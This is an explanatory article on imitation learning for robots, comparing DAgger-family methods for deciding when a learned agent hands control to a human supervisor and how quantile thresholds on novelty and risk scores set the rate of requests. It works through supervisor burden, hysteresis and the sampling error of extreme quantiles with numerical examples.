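# Quantile thresholds for handing control from autonomous agents to human overseers

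## When a learned agent should hand control to a person

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task from examples of a person performing it. The person drives a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records each situation, called a state, and the action the person took. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a function from states to actions, to match the recorded actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem and needs nothing from the person after the recording ends. Engineers like imitation learning because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is easier than writing a formula that rewards good grasping.

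Learned agents work well in familiar situations but can fail badly in unfamiliar ones, so many systems keep a human supervisor who can take over. A switching rule determines whether the agent or the supervisor has control at each timestep. The rule has to transfer control to the supervisor before the agent fails, but not so often that the supervisor might as well do the whole job.

### Errors outside the demonstrations

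A policy learns from states the expert reached. Once it runs on its own, its actions determine which states come next. A small error can put it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and is likely to err again. Researchers call this compounding errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated this failure in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a policy trained on a person's laps kept falling off a track floating in space. More laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from the policy's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away, so its examples did not show how to get out when Mario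 was pressed against an obstacle, a position the trained policy often ended up in.

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits. One error can raise the loss at every later step, so the bound on the total added loss is T²ε, and in some problems the loss does grow at that rate. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, errors would add about Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

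Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later traced the quadratic growth partly to the way the policy is fitted. If training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with T, provided that the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent the expert's policy. Errors can grow faster for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for simple, smooth policies the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in T, even when the physical system is stable. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations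 alone can rule out exponential growth.

Compounding errors explain only some of what goes wrong. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) investigated why robot policies tend to do better when they carry out several predicted actions before looking again. They found that compounding errors played a part, but a bigger reason was that human demonstrators act on things they remember, which a policy that sees only the last frame or two has no access to.

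### Labels on the agent's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats. In early rounds it can also hand control to the expert at random steps, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, because a poor first policy wastes time in states that a better one would never visit.

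DAgger reduces the bound from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε measures error on the states that the agent's policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The improvement is large when the expert can recover within a few steps, because u is then small, but it disappears if u reaches T, as it can when a single mistake ruins the attempt. Recovery was possible on the kart track, and after 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy no longer fell off.

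Researchers disagree about whether the extra labels are worth their cost. Foster and colleagues showed that, when labels are counted in whole runs, interaction cannot beat behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about the problem. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, responded by counting individual labelled states. By that count, a variant of DAgger that asks about one state per round has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from and a label given on request does not cost too much more than a recorded one. In simulated walking and running tasks, the variant matched or beat behaviour cloning in several cases with half as many labels. It picks the state at random from the agent's latest run, so the result supports asking about individual states but does not show which ones to choose.

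### Human-gated and robot-gated control

In its basic form, DAgger collects actions from an expert that the machine never carries out. This is awkward for human drivers, who steer by feeling how the car responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that when a driver's commands take effect only some of the time, the driver perceives a lag in the controls and starts to steer differently, which spoils the labels. In their version, the person watches the agent drive, takes over on seeing it enter an unsafe state, keeps uninterrupted control until the car is safe again, and then hands it back. Only these stretches go into the training data. Such control is human-gated because the person decides when to step in. On a simulated road with parked cars to avoid, the method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues noted that it does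 not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly spot danger and react to it.

Human gating remains common in current robotics. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PathTime-VLA*, used it to adapt a vision-language-action model, a robot policy pretrained on images and text, and reached 57 successes in 60 trials over three tasks before any reinforcement learning. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, measured the effect of human corrections. When passing a marker pen from one hand to the other, their robot succeeded in 10% of trials after 200 demonstrations, 65% after another 50 episodes with corrections, and 70% after 50 more. On all four tasks that allowed a takeover, corrections did better than the same number of extra demonstrations. They also took more of the operator's time, an estimated 3.9 worker-hours per 100 episodes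 against 2.0 for demonstrations, partly because someone has to watch the robot while it works.

When one person supervises several machines, the need to watch them becomes the main obstacle. *ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), gives this as the reason for robot-gated control, in which the agent monitors itself and calls the supervisor, who can do other work in the meantime. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) adds that human-gated methods don't limit how often the person intervenes. But with robot gating, there may be nobody watching if the agent heads for failure without calling.

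### Scores, thresholds and quantiles

A robot-gated system computes a score for each state, with higher values meaning more cause for concern, and hands control to the supervisor when the score exceeds a threshold. Novelty scores measure how much a state differs from the training data, often by training several copies of the policy and checking how far their actions disagree. Risk scores estimate how likely the agent is to fail if it carries on.

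Picking the threshold by hand is hard because the scores have no natural unit. A warehouse supervisor can't interpret a disagreement of 0.03 between policy copies but can understand a rate of five calls per hundred steps. A quantile converts that rate into a score threshold. The 0.95 quantile of a set of scores is the value below which 95% of them fall.

Suppose a supervisor is willing to answer 5 requests per 100 states, and we have scores for 100 states, each from a separate attempt at a task. The threshold goes between the 95th and 96th scores, counting from the lowest, so exactly five scores lie above it if no two are equal. In general, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, where the request budget α is the share of timesteps at which the supervisor is willing to be called. Here α is 0.05. The count is exact only for the scores used to set the threshold. The next 100 states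 will produce about five requests if their scores are distributed like the old ones, and perhaps many more if the robot has moved to an unfamiliar building.

Now suppose that the agent, left alone, would fail from 8 of the 100 states. A miss is a failure for which no help was requested, and a false alarm is a request where none was needed. Residual risk is the chance of failure that remains with the switching rule in force. If the supervisor always succeeds when called, the outcome depends on how well the score ranks the states:

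| Quality of the score | Requests | Failures caught | False alarms | Misses | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance (average) | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 7.6% |
| Fairly good | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4% |
| Perfect | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3% |

The supervisor answers five requests in every row, so even the perfect score leaves three of the eight failures. A supervisor who sometimes fails after taking over would raise the residual risk in every row.

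In practice an engineer cannot fill in such a table completely. The engineer can see a miss because the agent fails, but usually cannot recognize a false alarm, because after the person takes over, nobody learns what the agent would have done.

### What a request costs the supervisor

Five requests may cost a person two minutes or an afternoon. Hoque and colleagues measure supervisor burden in *ThriftyDAgger* as

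B = C(L + I)

where C is the expected number of context switches from agent to human in an episode, L is the delay that each one causes, and I is the average number of human actions per intervention, one intervention being an unbroken stretch of human control. The unit is the timestep, the time one action takes. L covers both ends of the intervention: putting down other work and grasping the situation at the start, and handing back control at the end.

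*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, gives an example that shows why the delay matters. One supervisor takes over 10 times for 2 actions each, and another takes over twice for 10 actions each. If the delay is 30 steps per intervention, the first spends 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 steps and the second 2 × (30 + 10) = 80. With no delay, each would spend 20. A budget on requests is therefore a good proxy for burden when L is large compared with I, as when the supervisor has to walk across a factory floor. It is a poor proxy when the supervisor is already at the controls and each rescue is long.

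The formula leaves out time spent watching. For robot-gated control that is reasonable, but it makes human-gated control look cheaper than it is.

### Three quantities that a budget can confuse

A quantile threshold directly sets only the share of steps that trigger a request for human control. A request budget of 1% therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will work 1% of the time, or that the agent will fail in no more than 1% of cases. The share of time under human control and the share of failures caught are separate quantities.

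The time a person spends in control also depends on how long each intervention lasts. If the agent makes r requests per step it controls, and each request leads to I human actions, then the human share of all steps is rI / (1 + rI). At r = 0.01, interventions of 5 actions give the person about 5% of the steps, and interventions of 50 actions give a third. In Hoque and colleagues' simulated peg-insertion experiment, which set the budget at 0.01, the person performed 42% of the actions in successful training episodes, an average of 43.6 against the robot's 60.0. Requests ran somewhat above the budget, at about 1.5 per hundred robot actions, but the human share was high mostly because each intervention lasted roughly 50 actions. A separate rule for handing control back determines that length.

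The share of failures caught depends on how well the score ranks the states, how many failures there are to catch, and whether the request for help arrives before the damage is done. Zhu and colleagues let their operator rewind the robot by up to five seconds before taking over, so that the correction could begin before the error had grown. They could not do this when the task was to rotate a pen within one hand, because moving the robot back does not return the pen to its earlier position, and that task received no corrections.

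Requests are also far easier to count than averted failures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupted Claude Code, its coding agent, and how often the agent stopped itself. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. This is some evidence that the requests track difficulty, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and counts alone don't show whether a stop was needed.

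## Earlier rules with thresholds set by hand

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers tried several scores for deciding when a learned agent should hand over control. Most compared the score with a raw number that an engineer had picked and often had to pick again for the next task.

### A classifier of predicted disagreement

One sign of trouble is that the agent is about to do something the supervisor would not do. But measuring this disagreement directly means asking the supervisor at every step. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by training a second network to predict it. Their method is called SafeDAgger. For an agent π and a supervisor π*, the disagreement in state s is

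ε(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²

Zhang and Cho labelled a state unsafe if ε(s) exceeded a threshold τ. They trained a classifier to predict these labels, partly on examples they kept out of the agent's training. When the classifier predicts "unsafe", the supervisor takes control, and only those states go into the agent's training data.

Zhang and Cho tested the method in a car-racing simulator. The supervisor was a program that knew the exact position of every car, while the agent saw only a camera image. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and they set τ at 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05. They chose it so that about 20% of the initial training examples would count as unsafe, and the actual share was 22.3%. The first threshold of this kind was therefore already close to a quantile, but they computed it once, from data on the supervisor's own driving, and kept it fixed while the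 agent changed.

With the classifier in place, an agent trained only on demonstrations drove the three test tracks without fault. The supervisor program drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic, well below the 22.3% of training examples marked unsafe. Its share fell further with each round of training, with τ unchanged, because the agent's errors shrank and exceeded the threshold in fewer states. This is a welcome kind of threshold drift, but it means nobody could have worked out the supervisor's workload from τ.

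### Variance across several policies

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that a single limit on disagreement is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. A steering error that does no harm on an open road can cause a crash beside a wall. They therefore added a second condition. As a novelty score, their method uses the variance of the actions proposed by several networks trained on the same data. Menda and colleagues call this variance doubt. The agent may act only if

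σ²(s) ≤ χ and ‖ā(s) − a*(s)‖² ≤ τ

where σ² is the variance, ā is the networks' average action, a* is the expert's action, and χ and τ are thresholds chosen in advance.

Using doubt as a proxy for closeness to danger assumes that experts avoid dangerous states, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to danger to reach the goal.

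The disagreement condition needs the expert's real action. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method built on this one, describes the expert as providing an action at every timestep. A human expert would then have no time for other work, although robot gating was meant to free up that time. The doubt condition can run without the expert, and it also performed better in Menda and colleagues' experiments, which used computer programs as experts. On an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright, the doubt condition with χ = 0.001 produced no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds. The disagreement condition produced failures at both thresholds they tried, 0.1 and 0.05, because it let the agent carry on in some dangerous states where its action matched the expert's by chance.

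Menda and colleagues said they had no method for choosing χ and τ. In one pendulum experiment, however, they used something close to a request budget. They fixed the share of the state space in which the agent could act, and before each round they searched for thresholds that gave that share. This works for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, because a computer can check a grid covering all possible states. It is not practical for a robot with dozens of state variables. When they kept the thresholds fixed, the region in which the agent could act grew as training went on.

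### A threshold learned from human interventions

HG-DAgger, the human-gated method described earlier, takes its threshold from the supervisor's behaviour. Each time the driver takes over, the computer records the agent's doubt at that moment. Kelly and colleagues define doubt as

d = ‖diag(C)‖₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the networks' actions. Its diagonal holds one variance for each part of the action, here steering and speed, and d is the length of that list of variances treated as a vector. If the driver takes over N times during training, with doubts d₁ to d_N in order, the threshold is the average of the last quarter:

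τ = (4/N) × (sum of the last N/4 doubts)

With 40 takeovers, τ is the mean of the values from the last ten. Kelly and colleagues left out the earlier values because they came from less trained policies, which behave less like the final one.

To test the threshold, they started the trained policy in simulated states with doubt above and below τ. Both groups came from the same limited range of positions, speeds and headings, so the high-doubt states were not hopeless cases. Starting from low-doubt states, the car collided about 0.6 times and left the road about 0.6 times per kilometre, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 times from high-doubt states. The exact value of τ also mattered, because raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe in a map of one road layout.

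Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and behaviour-cloning policies each had one collision, and DAgger left the road once while behaviour cloning left it six times. They warned that this was too little data for firm conclusions. The experiment also tests the policies rather than the threshold.

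They used τ only to assess the finished policy and left automatic handover to future work. τ would have weaknesses as a switching rule. Because it is an average, some of the recorded doubts lie below it, and the agent would not have requested a handover at those moments even though the driver saw a need to take over. It also depends on the driver's temperament, since a cautious driver who takes over early will tend to produce a low threshold and many requests, whether or not the eventual supervisor has time to answer them.

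### Separate thresholds for calling and returning

SafeDAgger uses the same test to call the supervisor and to return control. If the score hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. Control engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one threshold to switch on and a lower one to switch off. A thermostat also uses two thresholds so that the heating doesn't start and stop every few seconds.

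Suppose the scores over ten steps are 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, regardless of who is in control. With a single threshold of 1.0, the supervisor takes over three times, for one step each. With hysteresis, where control returns to the agent only after the score falls below 0.5, the supervisor takes over once and acts from the second step through the eighth, or seven steps. If each intervention adds a delay of 30 steps, the burden formula given earlier yields 3 × (30 + 1) = 93 steps for the single threshold and 30 + 7 = 37 for hysteresis. With no delay, the single threshold has the lower burden, at 3 steps against 7. The two burdens are equal at a delay of 2 steps.

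LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, adds hysteresis to SafeDAgger. While the supervisor is acting, the system decides when to return control by comparing the supervisor's action with the one the agent would have taken, instead of relying on the classifier's prediction. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the agent sees a wider range of states.

Hoque and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained policy in place of the human supervisor. LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches, counting switches in both directions, and its policies performed as well or better. Its interventions were longer, so the total burden depended on the delay from each switch. LazyDAgger's burden was lower at any delay on one task, but on the other two it was lower only if each switch took more than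 4.3 timesteps and 7.6 timesteps, respectively.

They then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person as supervisor and no further learning. Each method had ten trials:

| Method | Successes | Context switches, both directions | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
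| LazyDAgger rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

This is a large improvement for nine extra human actions, but it is not evidence for separate thresholds, because Hoque and colleagues set the return threshold equal to the calling threshold in the fabric trials. The gain came from checking the person's real action before returning control. SafeDAgger's classifier often gave control back too early, and five of its eight failures were trials that ran out of time.

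The simulated tasks did use a return threshold lower than the calling threshold, at a tenth or a half of its value. Lowering it further in these tasks tended to raise both the agent's performance and the supervisor's workload, but the calling threshold affected the results more.

Neither change helps when the agent fails to call the supervisor at all. Three of SafeDAgger's failures on the fabric task and both of LazyDAgger's were of this kind. The two methods use the same rule to decide when to call.

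### Why a raw cutoff does not transfer

When Hoque and colleagues later compared ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger on robot manipulation, they set SafeDAgger's threshold to 0.008, citing it as the value Zhang and Cho recommended. This marked about 20% of states as unsafe. Zhang and Cho's paper in fact gives 0.0025, less than a third of that value, which also marked about 20% of examples in the driving task.

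One reason for such differences is the choice of units. Suppose that a steering value of 1 means 30 degrees. If an engineer rewrites the driving program in degrees, every squared disagreement grows by a factor of 900, and the threshold of 0.0025 has to become 2.25. Left at 0.0025, it would call the supervisor whenever the two steering angles differed by more than a twentieth of a degree. The number of action components matters as well, because squared disagreement adds up across them, and so does the size of the agent's usual errors. The calling thresholds in published experiments vary accordingly:

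| Method | Task | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Simulated driving | 0.0025 | Zhang and Cho |
| SafeDAgger | Robot manipulation | 0.008 | Hoque and colleagues |
| LazyDAgger | Robot manipulation | 0.015 | Hoque and colleagues |
| LazyDAgger | Folding real fabric | 0.004 | Hoque and colleagues |
| EnsembleDAgger (doubt) | Pendulum | 0.001 | Menda and colleagues |
| EnsembleDAgger (doubt) | Simulated running | 0.02 to 0.5 | Menda and colleagues |
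| EnsembleDAgger | Simulated driving | 0.001 | *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* |
| EnsembleDAgger | Grid-world puzzles | 0.005 | *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* |

Rescaling the score helps somewhat. Hoque and colleagues expressed the calling threshold as a fraction of the largest possible disagreement and used 0.005 for all three walking and running tasks. The return threshold still had to differ between tasks. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *TubeDAgger* that LazyDAgger threshold pairs that did well in some environments failed in others. Tuning also takes time that the method is meant to save. Hoque and colleagues started from the value that marked 20% of the initial data as unsafe, adjusted it by hand, and had to repeat the experiment after each change.

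Another approach uses a score that has the same meaning in every task. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a pretrained model that monitors the robot and estimates its progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help when progress drops sharply or stalls. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the share of failed attempts that triggered a call and the share of successful attempts that did not. A rule tuned on three simulated tasks was on average as accurate on a fourth as a rule tuned for that task, though it called about 7% later. Tuning on only one task lowered average accuracy on the others by 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the tuning criterion. They then used one fixed setting on four real-robot tasks, and the robot's unaided success rate rose on all of them over two rounds of training. However, the rule reacts only once something has started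 to go wrong, and it does not let the supervisor control the number of calls.

A quantile threshold solves the problem of units because which states lie above it depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 900 multiplies the quantile by 900 too, so the same states lie above it. The same holds for any change of scale that preserves the order. But a fixed threshold has the advantage that requests can become rarer as the agent improves, as they did with SafeDAgger. By contrast, a threshold that the system keeps resetting to the 0.95 quantile of recent scores will go on producing requests at about 5% of steps, even if the agent has become nearly perfect.

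A quantile also can't correct a score that puts states in the wrong order. Suppose the agent and the supervisor disagree by 0.04 while the robot arm moves through empty space, where the difference is harmless, and by 0.01 as the gripper closes on an object, where the difference will make the robot drop the object. Any threshold low enough to catch the bad grasp will also trigger a call to the supervisor during the harmless movement. Variance across policies can miss risk in familiar states. The networks may all agree on how to place an object on a crowded shelf because the task is familiar, even though it requires more precision than any of them has. Hoque and colleagues made both criticisms in *ThriftyDAgger* and added a score that estimates the chance of failure directly.

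## ThriftyDAgger: thresholds computed as quantiles of novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger scores states for novelty and risk, and uses quantiles of those scores in place of hand-picked cutoffs. The supervisor sets only the request budget α, and the algorithm computes four thresholds from data, two for calling the supervisor and two for returning control to the robot. It needs an automatic test of success because it learns to estimate risk from which attempts reach the goal.

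In the main experiment by Hoque and colleagues, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a fixed cylinder within 175 steps. A person demonstrated the task 30 times, producing 2,687 state-action pairs, and behaviour cloning on these pairs produced an initial policy. The policy then ran alone to collect the states it visited. Next, the robot and supervisor shared control for 10,000 steps with α = 0.01, while the algorithm kept updating the policy, the risk score and the thresholds.

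### Novelty as disagreement among five policies

The policy consists of five neural networks. Each one trains on its own random resample of the supervisor's data, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all. The networks tend to agree where the supervisor gave many examples and to diverge where there were none. For an action with d components, the novelty of state s is

Novelty(s) = (1/d) × (Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Var_d)

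where Var_j is the variance of the five networks' values for component j.

In the ring task, an action has five components, each between −1 and 1: three move the gripper, one rotates it, and one opens or closes it. Suppose the networks agree on the first four, but for the last, three output +1 (close) and two output −1 (open). The variance of that component is 0.96, so the novelty is 0.96/5 = 0.192. A variance of 0.192 in every component would give the same novelty, so the score can't distinguish a three-to-two split over whether to let go of the ring from moderate disagreement about every component.

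An inconsistent supervisor can also raise the variance. Each network gives a single action for each state, so if the person sometimes rotated the gripper left and sometimes right from the same position, the networks have to fit conflicting examples and may disagree even in a familiar state. In the instructions released with their code, Hoque and colleagues ask the operator to break such ties the same way every time, for instance by always rotating in the shorter direction.

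### Risk as one minus the estimated chance of success

Another network, called a Q-function, supplies the risk score. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Here the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so

Q(s, a) = E[γᵏ × success]

where success is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it never does, k is the number of steps it takes, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The risk of a state is 1 − Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action the robot proposes.

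For each recorded step from state s_t to s_{t+1}, training minimises

J = ½ × (Q(s_t, a_t) − y_t)²

The target y_t is 1 if s_t is a goal state, and γ × Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})) otherwise. Once the network predicts 1 for goal states, the target is γ one step earlier, γ² two steps earlier, and so on. Targets are low in states from which the robot usually fails. The target uses the action that the robot would take next, so the score estimates the robot's chances of success even when the supervisor took the recorded step. Because a demonstration of about 90 steps reaches the goal only once, Hoque and colleagues filled 10% of each training batch with goal states.

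They set γ to 0.9999. A discount further from 1 would mix up danger with distance, as this comparison of two states shows:

| State | Risk at γ = 0.99 | Risk at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps from the goal, success certain | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 10 steps from the goal, success 50% likely | 0.55 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0.99, the safe state has the higher risk score, and the robot would tend to call for help at the start of each attempt. At γ = 0.9999, a success on the 175th step counts for 0.983, so Q is close to the undiscounted probability of success.

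Setting γ to exactly 1 would cause a problem when the robot gets stuck repeating the same action in the same state. The target is then γ times the current estimate, so with γ = 1 the two are equal and training leaves any estimate unchanged. With γ = 0.9999, only an estimate of zero is stable, but the correction is slow. Each exact update lowers the estimate by 0.01%, so halving it takes about 6,900 updates. A neural network can lower the estimate faster by generalising from similar failures. In practice, the score marked states as risky when the ring was wedged against the side of the cylinder.

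Training the Q-function requires examples of failure, and the supervisor's data contains few. One passage of the ThriftyDAgger paper describes training it on the supervisor's transitions alone, but the algorithm summary and pseudocode add the robot's. For the ring task, Hoque and colleagues ran ten test episodes with the current policy every 2,000 steps to collect failures. This is easy in a simulator, but Li and colleagues object that collecting failures may be undesirable or impossible where safety matters, which is where a good risk score would be most useful.

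On their project page, Hoque and colleagues argue that the Q-function can be fairly crude, since it only has to separate clearly risky states from the rest. That would be enough if the threshold fell between the two groups, but the threshold is a quantile, so its position depends on the share of states above it. If 8% of states are clearly risky and α is 0.01, the threshold falls inside the risky group, and small differences among risky states determine which ones lead to a call. If only 0.1% are risky, nine out of ten states above the threshold are safe.

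### A familiar state can still be dangerous

The novelty score can be low in familiar but dangerous states, such as when the arm lowers the ring onto the cylinder. Every demonstration includes this step, so the five networks may propose nearly the same movement, but if they share an error of a few millimetres, the ring will catch on the rim. Hoque and colleagues give another example, moving a fork close to a person's mouth. The risk score can flag such bottlenecks because it is learned from what happened after the robot reached them.

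Risk alone would not be enough either. The gripper might close beside the ring and the arm carry on without it. The supervisor never did this, so the Q-function has little data about such states, and its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Novelty is more reliable here because the networks were not trained on examples of these states, so their predictions are likely to differ. The project page by Hoque and colleagues shows two episodes from early in training. In one, the robot missed a grasp and novelty triggered a call to the supervisor. In the other, the ring started in an awkward position and risk triggered the call.

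The robot calls if either score is above its threshold, so a novel state triggers a call whatever its risk. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the risk score matters only in states that are not novel, where it is more trustworthy. But risk scores in novel states also affect the risk threshold, which is a quantile over all the states the robot has visited. If the Q-function wrongly gives many novel states a high risk, they can fill the top 1% and push the threshold above the risk of the delicate placement, which the robot would then attempt without calling.

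### The four thresholds

Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds as follows:

| Decision | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Call the supervisor if either score is above its threshold | Risk | (1 − α) quantile over states the robot has visited |
| | Novelty | (1 − α) quantile over states the robot has visited |
| Return control if both scores are below their thresholds | Risk | Median over states the robot has visited |
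| | Action discrepancy | Mean over states the supervisor has visited |

During an intervention, ThriftyDAgger replaces novelty with action discrepancy, SafeDAgger's squared difference between the robot's and supervisor's actions. It measures this discrepancy directly, as LazyDAgger does.

The algorithm applies the calling test at every step under robot control. If either score is too high, the supervisor acts from that state. The algorithm then applies the return test to the state in which the supervisor has just acted, and the result determines who controls the next step. An intervention can therefore be as short as one action.

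Changing the budget requires no retraining, since a new α only picks a different position in the sorted lists of scores. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering α at night, when fewer operators are available, and setting it higher during training than after deployment.

The quantile rule also works with novelty and risk scores unlike ThriftyDAgger's own. *ASkDAgger* (2025) describes a later system in which a robot learns from requested demonstrations, and compares it with a version of ThriftyDAgger rebuilt for a policy that assigns a value to every pixel where the robot might act. In this version, novelty is the entropy of those values, a measure of how spread out they are, averaged over five runs of the network with random parts switched off. Risk is one minus the highest value.

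### Why interventions last long

The robot asks the human to take over when its risk is in the top fraction α of visited states, but it regains control only when its risk is in the bottom half. This hysteresis has a very wide gap, so at α = 0.01, whoever already has control keeps it in the 49% of states between the two limits.

Suppose the risk in an ordinary attempt falls steadily from 0.6 at the first step to zero at the hundredth, so that the median is 0.3 and the robot passes it around step 50. In one attempt, the ring jams at step 20 and the robot calls the supervisor, who frees it in 3 actions. The arm is now back where it would normally be at step 20, where the risk is 0.48. The robot handles that level alone in every ordinary attempt, but because it is above the median, the supervisor has to continue for about 30 more actions. If the return threshold were the 0.8 quantile instead,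 the robot would regain control almost as soon as the ring was free. Hoque and colleagues note that choosing a different quantile adjusts the length of interventions.

The other condition may add to the delay. The algorithm averages action discrepancy over data the policy has already trained on. During an intervention, the supervisor reaches states that are not in that data, where the policy's error is likely to be higher than the average.

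When Hoque and colleagues removed risk from both the calling rule and the return rule, interventions in successful training episodes averaged about 8 actions instead of about 50. Some of the difference may arise because different states triggered calls, but it is large enough to suggest that the median requirement accounts for much of the interventions' length.

### The combined rate of two tests

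Suppose the robot has visited 200 states and α is 0.05. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 190th risk score is 0.41 and the 191st is 0.45. A threshold of 0.43 leaves ten states above it, or 5%. The 190th and 191st novelty scores are 0.0030 and 0.0034, so a threshold of 0.0032 also leaves ten. The number of states that trigger a call depends on how far the two groups of ten overlap:

| Overlap | States that trigger a call | Share |
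|---|---|---|
| All ten are the same | 10 | 5% |
| Five are the same | 15 | 7.5% |
| Scores are independent (average) | 19.5 | 9.75% |
| None are the same | 20 | 10% |

The share of states above at least one threshold is 2α minus the share above both. If the scores are independent, this equals 1 − (1 − α)², which gives 9.75% at α = 0.05 and 1.99% at α = 0.01. Novelty and risk are probably not independent, because a robot is more likely to fail in an unfamiliar state. But ThriftyDAgger uses both scores because each should detect states that the other misses, and the fewer states exceed both thresholds, the closer the share is to 2α.

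Hoque and colleagues checked novelty calls and risk calls against the budget separately, although the definition of α suggests a limit on their total. A supervisor who sets α to 1% could therefore face up to 2% in total.

Setting each threshold at the (1 − α/2) quantile guarantees that no more than α of the visited states trigger a call, but if both thresholds flag the same states, only half the budget is used. A more exact method is to rank the 200 states by each score, give every state the higher of its two ranks, and set a single threshold on that number. Barring ties, exactly ten states then trigger a call, however much the two scores overlap.

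All these percentages are of states, not calls. If the robot visited the 200 states alone, several of the high-scoring ones may have come in a row. With a supervisor available, the robot would call at the first of them, and the supervisor would be in control for the rest. Ten high-scoring states in two unbroken runs could lead to only two calls.

### Sampling error in an extreme quantile

A quantile near the edge of a distribution depends on very few observations. At α = 0.01, a sample of 1,000 states leaves ten above the threshold. Another 1,000 states from the same distribution would give a somewhat different threshold, and with it a different request rate. If the scores are independent, the share of future states above the threshold will fall in the following ranges 95% of the time:

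| States in the sample | States above the threshold | Share of future states above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1% to 4.6% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

For a sample of n states, the typical error as a fraction of α is about

√((1 − α) / (nα))

With 1,000 states, this is 31% for α = 0.01, 14% for α = 0.05 and 3% for the median. ThriftyDAgger's risk threshold for returning control is therefore much more stable than its thresholds for calling the human.

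The samples in the experiments were small by this standard. A batch of ten test episodes in the ring task contains at most 1,750 states, so at most 17 would lie above a 1% threshold. Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. Each batch of five test episodes in that task had at most 500 states, so at most five would lie above the threshold.

Correlation between timesteps makes this worse. A robot that is stuck for five steps produces five nearly identical scores, which carry little more information than one. If high scores always come in runs of five, the ten states above the threshold amount to two separate events, and the typical error grows by a factor of √5, from 31% to about 70%. In the cable task, all five states could come from a single snag, and the threshold would depend heavily on whether the cable snagged during those five episodes.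 The sample needs more episodes, because more steps from the same few episodes add little information.

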